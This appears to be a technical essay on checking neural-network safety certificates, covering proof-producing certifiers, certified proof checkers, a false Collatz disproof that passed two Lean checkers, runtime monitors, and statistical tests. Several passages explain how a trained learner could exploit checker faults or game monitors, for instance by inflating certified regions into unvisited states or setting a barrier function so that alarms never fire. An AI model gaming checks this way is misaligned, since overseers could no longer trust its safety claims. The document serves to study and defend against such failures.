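The one-dimensional system from the earlier sections shows the limits of each separation. It has a growth factor of 1.5 and is safe for |x| ≤ 2. Five teams estimated the growth factor, and choosing the largest region selected the estimate of 1.3, which certified states up to |x| = 3.33. New measurements taken after that choice would probably give an estimate near 1.5 and expose the mistake. But if the error came from a sensor that reads too low, new measurements from the same sensor would repeat it, and two dynamics models fitted to them would give the same wrong answer.

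A final check can easily lose its independence from training, even if the learner never receives its verdicts. If engineers train twenty learners and release the one that passes, they are using the check to select a learner, and this selection favours learners that happen to exploit the check's errors.

### Certifiers that output proofs

Writing a second certifier takes a lot of work, and a mature certifier is too large for anyone to prove all of its code correct. An easier way to keep the checking code separate is to have the certifier output a proof with each verdict and have a much smaller program, the proof checker, confirm it. Confirming a proof takes only simple arithmetic, even when finding it requires a long search.

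If a certifier reports a violation, anyone can run the network on that input to confirm it. A report that no violation exists is harder to check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proofs for such reports to Marabou, the certifier whose 2023 version accepted 29 hidden counterexamples. Marabou handles networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are therefore linear in each of two cases. It splits the problem into these cases until it can rule out a violation in each one using only linear equations. The proof is a tree of the cases, with a short list of numbers for each final case.

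For example, take the policy that cancels 1.5x as far as its limits allow. For x between 0 and 2, let b = 1.5x − 1. The next state y is b if b is positive and zero otherwise, which is exactly what a ReLU unit computes. To prove that no such x leads to a next state of 2.1 or more, the certifier assumes that y ≥ 2.1 and finds a contradiction in both cases:

- **If b ≤ 0**, then y = 0, which contradicts y ≥ 2.1.
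- **If b ≥ 0**, then b − 1.5x + 1 = 0 and y − b = 0. Multiplying each equation by 1 and adding them gives y − 1.5x + 1 = 0. But y is at least 2.1 and x is at most 2, so the left side is at least 2.1 − 3 + 1 = 0.1.

The multipliers (1, 1) are the whole proof of the second case. The proof checker multiplies, adds and checks the sign of the result. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist exactly when the linear constraints contradict each other. If a faulty certifier reported that the system never leaves |x| ≤ 2.2, no multipliers would pass the check, because the state can move from 2.2 to 2.3. The proof checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility, because a faulty certifier might omit the case that contains the violation.

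Isac and colleagues tested the method on networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Marabou found no violation in 113 of the problems, and its proofs contained more than 1.46 million final cases. The proof checker rejected 77 of these cases, across 16 problems. A more precise general-purpose solver then proved all 77 in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's verdicts were right, although some of its proofs were flawed, probably because of rounding. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average, and checking them usually took less time than solving the problems.

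Few certifiers can do this, and in 2025 Isac and other colleagues still counted only a handful of attempts. The 2022 method also covers only networks made of linear pieces, so it excludes controllers with smooth units such as tanh.

### Making the proof checker trustworthy

The original proof checker used floating-point arithmetic, so it could make rounding errors of its own. In *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023) rewrote it in Imandra, a language for writing programs and proving statements about them. The new version calculates exactly, using as many digits as needed. On proofs for the aircraft networks, it was about 150 times slower than the original, but every check finished within 40 minutes.

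In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) then proved that the core of the program is correct, meaning that if it accepts a list of multipliers, the constraints have no solution. They also proved that the two cases of a ReLU unit cover every possibility, and that the rules Marabou uses to narrow the range of a unit's input or output are valid. They have not yet combined these results into a proof for the whole program.

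Exact checking was much slower. On 90 test problems about a small navigating robot, the original checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof and the new one took about 106 seconds. Both accepted all the proofs. Desmartin and colleagues think much of the difference comes from their choice of data structures that are easy to reason about, so a faster version may be possible.

Proofs can also be very large, because Marabou records every intermediate result (lemma) it finds, including many that the final contradiction never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) removes these unused lemmas by working backwards from the contradiction. The multipliers show which bounds a contradiction depends on. In the example above, it depends on the lower bound on y and the upper bound on x, but not on the lower bound on x. The method keeps the lemmas that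 established the necessary bounds, then the lemmas behind those, and deletes the rest. A further step looks for dependencies that a lemma does not need.

The best version made proofs 37% to 82% smaller on average, depending on the set of problems, and reduced checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to Marabou's running time.

A proof check that takes 106 seconds is too slow to affect the reward in a training process that measures the certified region thousands of times. Checking only the final certificate is enough to stop a certifier error from enlarging the region that engineers use, but by then the learner may have spent most of its training exploiting such an error. Checking a few certificates during training would reveal this sooner.

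### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker confirms that a set of equations has no solution, but not that the equations correctly describe the intended problem. In the 2022 system, Marabou simplified each problem before it started recording the proof, so a mistake in the simplification could change the problem without the checker detecting it. The equations also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, so the proof does not account for the rounding errors that Szász and colleagues and Murray studied.

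For a controller, the equations include the dynamics model. The faulty sensor in an earlier section led engineers to use a growth factor of 1.25 instead of 1.5. When b is positive, the next state is then 1.25x − 1. To prove that no x up to 4 leads to a next state of 4.1 or more, the certifier can use the multipliers (1, 1) again:

y − 1.25x + 1 ≥ 4.1 − 5 + 1 = 0.1.

This proof is valid for the wrong system, so it certifies states up to 4 when the true limit is 2. Using exact arithmetic does not change that result.

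Extra checkers also don't help if the specification is wrong. Karazoupis (2026) demonstrated this in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* with the Goldbach conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so 6 − 20 = 0. The condition (p + q) − n = 0 therefore looks like p + q = n but is much weaker, since p = q = 3 satisfies it for every even n from 6 upwards. Karazoupis used this kind of subtraction to write a misleading version of the conjecture, and all six checks by kernels, the core programs that check proofs, accepted its proof. In a separate test of 999,998 even numbers, 3 + 3 was the correct sum for only one.

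A specification can also be wrong because it is too strong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how to interpret such proofs, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that does not exclude zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and has no valid proof. Errors that make a claim too strong therefore tend to be noticed when the proof fails, while errors that make it too weak only make the proof easier.

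Reading the statement carefully is the obvious remedy, but this can be a lot of work. The company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claims to have checked the hardest definitions, and considers the success of the proof the best evidence that they are right. A sound proof may also prove something other than the headline claim. OpenAI published 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

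Independent checking is easier for controllers because a person can read the list of unsafe states and the limit on disturbances, which may fit on one page. However, nobody can judge a dynamics model by reading the parameters of five neural networks.

### A false proof that passed two checkers

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with help from AI. The conjecture states that every starting number N eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly replace it with N/2 when it is even and 3N + 1 when it is odd. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language.

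In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), traces the false proof's acceptance to two unrelated faults. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain data-type definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but an older version failed to check a name in another kind of expression. In the part that the kernel did not check, the false proof used an expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted.

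Three days after the disproof appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and reported the fault. Lean's developers proposed a fix within an hour. Nanoda's fault had been fixed about a week earlier, but an outdated version accepted the disproof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda.

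De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two different faults. He adds that users need current versions of both programs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the official note on the repair, gives the same advice to anyone who might receive malicious proofs.

### How much a second checker adds

If two checkers with unrelated faults each accept 1% of false proofs, it is reasonable to expect both to accept only 1 in 10,000 proofs that are wrong by accident. This estimate does not apply to the Collatz disproof, which was built to trigger both faults. A learner could also move towards false claims that both checkers accept, if such claims exist and earn a reward.

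A second checker can still make this less likely. If the learner is rewarded only when both checkers accept, 1 in 10,000 of its early false proofs earns a reward, compared with 1 in 100 for a single checker. Much of that protection disappears if each checker contributes half the reward, because the learner can then discover one fault at a time. A reward should therefore require both checkers to accept.

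Separately maintained programs can also share a design. Another Lean checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because its developers had copied the kernel's method for handling these definitions. Running both checkers therefore gave no extra protection against this fault. Lean4lean is part of a project to prove that the kernel is correct, and de Moura expects that the proof would have exposed the fault once it reached the code for these definitions.

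Running a checker in a separate process protects against some attacks but not others. A few days before the Collatz repair, Lean's developers fixed another kernel fault, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. That fault did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs, but the Collatz fault did.

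In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who works on the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that separate proof checkers are worthwhile. Paulson knows of no case in which one detected an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and compares storing full proofs to towing a spare car that also breaks down. Paulson would rather make kernels smaller by building complex data types from a few basic axioms instead of adding them to the kernel. Mistakes in building them then cannot make a false theorem provable. The Collatz fault was in the kernel's support for one such data type.

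Two days later, de Moura reported some evidence for the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had helped the Lean developers search the kernel with a cybersecurity AI system. They found several more programming mistakes, and nanoda caught all of them. But these came from a deliberate search, so they are not examples of a checker exposing a false proof that someone had trusted. The 77 cases that Marabou's proof checker rejected are not such examples either, because their conclusions were true.

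Paulson's comparison leaves out another benefit of storing proofs. After engineers fix a fault in a proof checker, they can run the new version on every old proof without repeating the search that produced the proof.

The quick repairs are less reassuring for certified regions than for mathematics. The hour it took to propose a fix is counted from when someone reported the fault, and people had good reason to examine a disproof of a famous conjecture. A certificate for |x| ≤ 2.1 in a system that is safe only up to 2 would surprise nobody, so a learner could exploit the fault that allowed it for an entire training run before anyone had a reason to look for it.

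### Attacking a certifier before training

Fuzzing is one way to look for wrong acceptances before training starts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* recommends. A program generates many unusual inputs, runs the certifier on them and looks for wrong verdicts.

The main difficulty is recognizing a wrong verdict. One method is to use cases with known answers, such as the hidden counterexamples and prepared explanations described in an earlier section. Another is to change something that should not affect the result. For example, rescaling two layers of a network without changing its outputs should not enlarge its true safe region, so a sudden jump in the size of the certified region suggests a fault.

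The choice of test cases matters. The first section described an unsound certifier that tests twenty random states and accepts a region if none of them leaves the region in one step. The table shows how often this certifier accepts four false claims about the one-dimensional system, which is safe only up to 2.

| Claimed safe region | Chance of wrong acceptance |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 3% |
| Up to 3 | 9% |
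| Up to 2.2 | 54% |
| Up to 2.02 | 94% |

A tester who tried only large errors could easily conclude that this certifier works. Testing it on barely false claims reveals its flaw almost immediately. A learner is also likely to reach these claims first as its region grows past the true limit.

Passing many tests is still weak evidence that a checker will reject a learner's false claims. If the checker wrongly accepts none of 3,000 random false claims, its error rate on claims of that kind is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But training can lead the learner to claims of a different kind, where the error rate may be much higher. A stronger test is to train a disposable learner solely to get false claims accepted, as Kirchner and colleagues did with their sneaky provers. This disposable learner should be at least as capable as the one that engineers plan to train.

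The Lean searches show that AI systems can already find faults in software that people have examined closely. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve kernel changes, some of which only add precautions. Two of the twelve fixed faults that could make even comparator accept a false proof, unless users also ran a checker such as nanoda. One was the Collatz fault, and the other was found in the search with Selsam. Lean's developers also added the Collatz exploit to a permanent set of tests, so that a later change can't reintroduce the fault unnoticed.

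### Outside assessors of AI developers

AI companies face an organizational version of this problem when they ask outsiders to assess their work, because the outsiders may still depend on the developer for practical help. This comparison is not evidence about how learners behave.

Anthropic asked the mathematician who writes Xena to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which contained 13 million lines of Lean code. The mathematician's own computer ran out of memory, and the code compiled only after Anthropic temporarily provided a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Until then, the mathematician declined to make any claims about the proof.

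## Testing certificates against the running system

Observing the real system can reveal that a certificate rests on the wrong dynamics, which a proof checker cannot detect. Suppose the engineers with the faulty sensor have repaired it but still use the growth factor of 1.25 that it gave them. From x = 1.9 under full control, their dynamics model predicts a next state of 1.375, but the system moves to 1.85. This reveals the error while the controller can still bring the state back to zero. From x = 3, the model predicts 2.75, but the system moves to 3.5. This reveals the same error, but by then no permitted control can prevent a violation.

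### Verifying only the states ahead

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a controller and raises a warning when a condition fails. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) presents a monitor that verifies a barrier certificate only where the system could soon go. This takes much less computation than checking the whole state space, because a six-dimensional grid with 100 points per side has a trillion points, while a single trajectory needs only about 100.

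At each step, the monitor does the following:

1. Observe the current state.
2. Compute a region that contains every state the system could reach within a fixed lookahead time. This takes the equations of motion and the limits on the controls, but not the policy.
3. If the region contains no unsafe state, continue.
4. Otherwise, verify the barrier conditions along the part of the certified region's edge that the system could reach. For ReLU networks, this means solving small sets of linear inequalities.
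5. If a condition fails, warn the operator or switch to a backup controller.

The warning has to come early enough for the backup to work, so the lookahead must exceed the backup's reaction time by two observation intervals. A vehicle that needs 3 seconds to stop and observes its state every 0.1 seconds needs a lookahead of 3.2 seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulation of one satellite approaching another. For one certificate, verification of the whole state space had not finished after two hours. The monitor found violations on 5 of 323 trajectories with a lookahead of 40 steps, and on 164 with a lookahead of 200. It took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, within the 100-millisecond control interval. A warning means that some reachable state breaks a condition of the certificate, which can happen even when the satellite is not about to leave its safe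 zone.

However, this monitor still relies on the equations of motion. If they used a growth factor of 1.25, it would predict 2.75 from x = 3 and find nothing wrong. Each new observation corrects the starting point of the prediction but not the equations, so the method is better at finding a bad certificate than errors in the equations.

### Repairing the policy and the certificate

An earlier monitor does not need the equations. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, evaluate the barrier function h at successive observed states and estimate its rate of change from the difference:

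[h(next state) − h(current state)] / time between observations.

If h falls faster than the certificate allows, the monitor flags the state, even if nothing unsafe has happened yet. A second version of the monitor also estimates how soon a violation could occur, given a limit on acceleration. Yu and colleagues then retrain the policy and the certificate together on the flagged states.

They tried this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The table shows the share of flight time that met each condition.

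| Training | No collision | Inside the certified region | h changes as required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 93.99% | 87.03% | 45.38% |
| Retrained on collisions only | 96.61% | not reported | not reported |
| Retrained on certificate violations too | 99.13% | 100% | 90.66% |

Only the first column measures safety, since the second could rise just because the new certificate covers more states. Collisions also became rarer, so the policy did improve. In a similar experiment with a ship, the policy was already almost perfectly safe and the researchers retrained only the certificate, so violations fell because the certificate improved rather than because the ship became safer.

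The method gives no guarantee after repair. On the drone, h still violated its condition about 9% of the time. Yu and colleagues recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

### Evidence as a bet

Random disturbances make monitoring harder, because a valid certificate may allow occasional bad steps as long as its condition holds on average. Repeating an ordinary statistical test doesn't solve this, because a false alarm becomes more likely with each test. Twenty independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

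*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a monitor that needs no dynamics model. Unlike with h, low values of the paper's barrier function B are safe. If B is never negative, is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and has an expected value that never rises from one step to the next, then the probability of ever becoming unsafe from a starting state x₀ is at most B(x₀).

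The monitor bets against the last condition. Its evidence M starts at 1. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ using only past observations, and after the step it multiplies M by

1 + λ·[B(next state) − B(current state)].

The stake cannot exceed 1/B(current state), so M cannot become negative. If the certificate is valid, the average factor is at most 1, whatever the stake. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however long the episode lasts.

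For example, let α be 5%, so the alarm sounds when M reaches 20. Suppose B starts at 0.02 and at each step either doubles or drops to zero, with equal probability. B's expected value stays the same, so the certificate is valid. With the largest permitted stake, M also doubles or drops to zero. It passes 20 only after five doublings in a row, which has a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. If the environment changes so that B doubles 90% of the time, the probability of an alarm rises to 59%.

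Always betting the maximum can waste evidence. If B falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.40, M ends at 4. M would reach 20 if the monitor bet nothing during the fall and the maximum during the climb. Cao and colleagues approximate this strategy by setting the stake based on recent changes in B.

For a valid certificate, the alarm rate from any starting state was at most 0.9% with the adaptive stake and at most 4.8% with the maximum stake. For a certificate that a new disturbance had made invalid, 82% of starting states had an alarm rate above 5% with the adaptive stake, compared with 18% with the maximum stake. For a certificate that was wrong from the start, the figures were 79% and 24%.

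The guarantee covers one episode at a time, because M resets to 1 for each episode. To limit the risk of any false alarm over 20 episodes to 5%, engineers would have to set α to 0.25% per episode, which delays detection. The absence of an alarm also doesn't show that a certificate is valid.

Cao and colleagues also tested a learned robot-arm policy with faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand. The arm left its permitted workspace in 46.1% of 180 runs without an alarm, and in 10.6% when an alarm locked its joints. It rarely completed its task either way (5.6% of runs with the alarm, 6.7% without). The 10.6% figure came from using a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which by their formula raises the limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%. With the standard threshold, 22.2% of runs were still unsafe. In some runs the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps,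 before the monitor had enough evidence.

### Adjusting a safety filter to prediction errors

A safety filter replaces a proposed action with a cautious one when it predicts danger. If the filter learned what is dangerous from a wrong dynamics model, it may intervene too late. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) make the filter more cautious when its predictions turn out to be wrong.

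The dynamics model predicts a compressed description of what the robot's cameras will show next. After each step, the filter measures the prediction error as the distance between this prediction and the description computed from the real images. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, and judges the proposed action by the worst outcome within that radius.

The radius adapts, and in the main experiments the target is for errors to exceed it on 20% of steps. Each time an error exceeds the radius, a control parameter falls by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius. Each time an error stays within the radius, the parameter rises by 0.01. These adjustments balance at the 20% target.

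Capping the radius stops the filter from considering meaningless states but weakens the guarantee. For a simulated robot arm, Cao and Bansal's theorem limits the share of steps with errors beyond the radius to 30% + 17/T with 95% probability, where T is the number of steps. For an episode of 100 steps, the limit is 47%. The theorem also assumes that new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, but the filter's interventions can make them differ. Cao and Bansal call the method reactive and claim no formal guarantee of safety.

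The experiments are more encouraging. A simulated car entered a slippery area where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The prediction error rose at once, and the filter steered the car away from an obstacle. With another method, which checked for disagreement among several networks, the car crashed because the networks all made the same wrong prediction. The five networks in CRABS could fail in the same way. On a real robot arm with delayed camera images, Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. In one set of simulations, the disagreement method had fewer failures than their filter, but it often stalled without finishing the task.

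Similar feedback can replace the smoothness bound that SafeOpt needs. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) adjust the safe set after observing whether each trial was safe. They prove a limit on the share of unsafe trials without assuming anything about the safety function. But the user must permit some violations, so the method is unsuitable if a single violation would destroy the machine.

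### A theorem that does not trust the critic

Another approach sets the allowance for prediction errors before the robot acts. *Certify, Then Select* (Moroncelli and Roveda, 2026) controls robots with a fixed policy that can propose many short action sequences. The method usually draws eight, certifies each one, and executes the certified sequence that a learned critic rates highest. The critic estimates only how likely the robot is to complete its task.

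Take a rule that the robot must not touch a moving obstacle. A sequence can be certified only if, at every step,

predicted clearance − δ − q ≥ 0.

Moroncelli and Roveda prove that if the robot stays within δ of its predicted position and the obstacle within q of its forecast position, every certified sequence is safe, however wrong the critic is. With a predicted clearance of 10 cm, δ = 3 cm and q = 5 cm, at least 2 cm of clearance remains. If the robot's error is 9 cm, the guarantee no longer applies and the robot may hit the obstacle.

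The critic's errors do affect the task. When the method chose among 32 sequences instead of 8, its success rate in one experiment fell by 10 percentage points, to 77%, because having more options made it more likely to pick a sequence that the critic overrated. The certifier had already rejected the sequences it could not certify, so selecting for the critic's errors reduced task performance rather than certified safety.

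The allowance q comes from recorded obstacle movements, using the largest error in each episode. With 99 recorded episodes and a permitted risk of 5%, it is based on the 95th smallest of these errors. The allowance is valid for any controller because the obstacle is assumed to ignore the robot. The robot's own error, which can depend on the chosen actions, is not calibrated. A critic could therefore favour action sequences for which the robot's predictions are too optimistic, though the experiments do not show this happening.

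In simulated tests of moving a can, 70% to 89% of episodes completed the task without breaking the new constraint, compared with 37% to 61% for a filter that edited unsafe actions. In another task, none of the 554 episodes with only certified actions had a violation, and every episode with a violation included a fallback action that had failed certification.

### Why the region must be fixed before the test

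Engineers can also test a finished system on complete, independent episodes. The method in *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) requires no access to the policy's parameters. If the true failure rate is 5%, the probability of 45 episodes without a failure is 0.95⁴⁵, or 9.9%. After 45 episodes without a failure, engineers can state with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For the same claim, they need 77 episodes if one fails and 306 if ten fail.

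The result applies only to the conditions tested. One navigation policy broke its safety limit or missed its goal in 2.9% of episodes without noise, but in 38.9% after GS and colleagues added a small amount of noise to its observations. They divided the permitted 10% chance of error among nine noise settings so that they could certify all nine together.

To test a certified region, engineers start episodes from random states inside it. *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees* (2026) stresses that the region must be fixed independently of these samples. Suppose engineers test the false claim that the one-dimensional system is safe for |x| ≤ 2.2, using 45 random starts and episodes long enough to show the failures. They would expect about four failures. If they then cut a tiny gap in the region around each failed start, the remaining region passes the test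 on the same 45 episodes, but almost 9% of it is still unsafe.

Choosing among regions causes a similar problem. If 20 candidate regions each have a failure rate of 5%, there is an 88% chance that at least one completes 45 test episodes without a failure. Reducing that chance to 10% would take 104 failure-free episodes for each candidate.

It is possible to fit a certificate and certify it on the same samples, but this takes more data. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) gives a sufficient number of samples:

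N ≥ (2 / (α₁·α₂)) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1).

Here m is the number of coefficients fitted, and δ is the permitted chance that the procedure certifies wrongly. The guarantee is that at least a share 1 − α₁ of states stay safe on the next step with probability at least 1 − α₂. If α₁, α₂ and δ are all 10%, ten coefficients require about 2,700 samples and a thousand require about 200,000.

A one-step guarantee also weakens over time. The bound in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) is (1 − ε)ᵏ for k steps, so with ε = 1% it guarantees only a 37% chance of staying in the region for 100 steps.

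### If training rewards the absence of alarms

Like the violation counts for CRABS, a monitor's record covers only states the system visits. Suppose the one-dimensional system always starts within |x| ≤ 0.5 and the policy keeps it there, while the policy's certificate covers |x| ≤ 4. A monitor that checks only whether the state leaves the certified region will never raise an alarm, even though half of that region is unsafe.

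This problem gets worse if training rewards a learner for a large certified region and few alarms. No study described here tests such a reward, so what follows is inference. The learner could enlarge the region into states it never visits, or avoid the states where its certificate is wrong. It could also set the barrier function B of Cao and colleagues to 1 everywhere. B would then satisfy every condition and never cause an alarm, but the guaranteed probability of staying safe would be zero.

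In one experiment, alarms disappeared without any gain in safety. On a simulated system with an added disturbance, 47% of trajectories raised an alarm, although none became unsafe. Retraining only the barrier function removed all the alarms. This repair was legitimate because the old certificate was invalid, but under a reward for fewer alarms it would also have scored as a gain in safety.

Engineers could test the certificate by running new episodes from random states across the whole certified region after the last training update, and keeping the results out of training. This is easy in a simulator, but it tests only the simulator's dynamics. On a real machine, starting near the edge of a region that may be wrongly certified could cause the failure the certificate was supposed to rule out.
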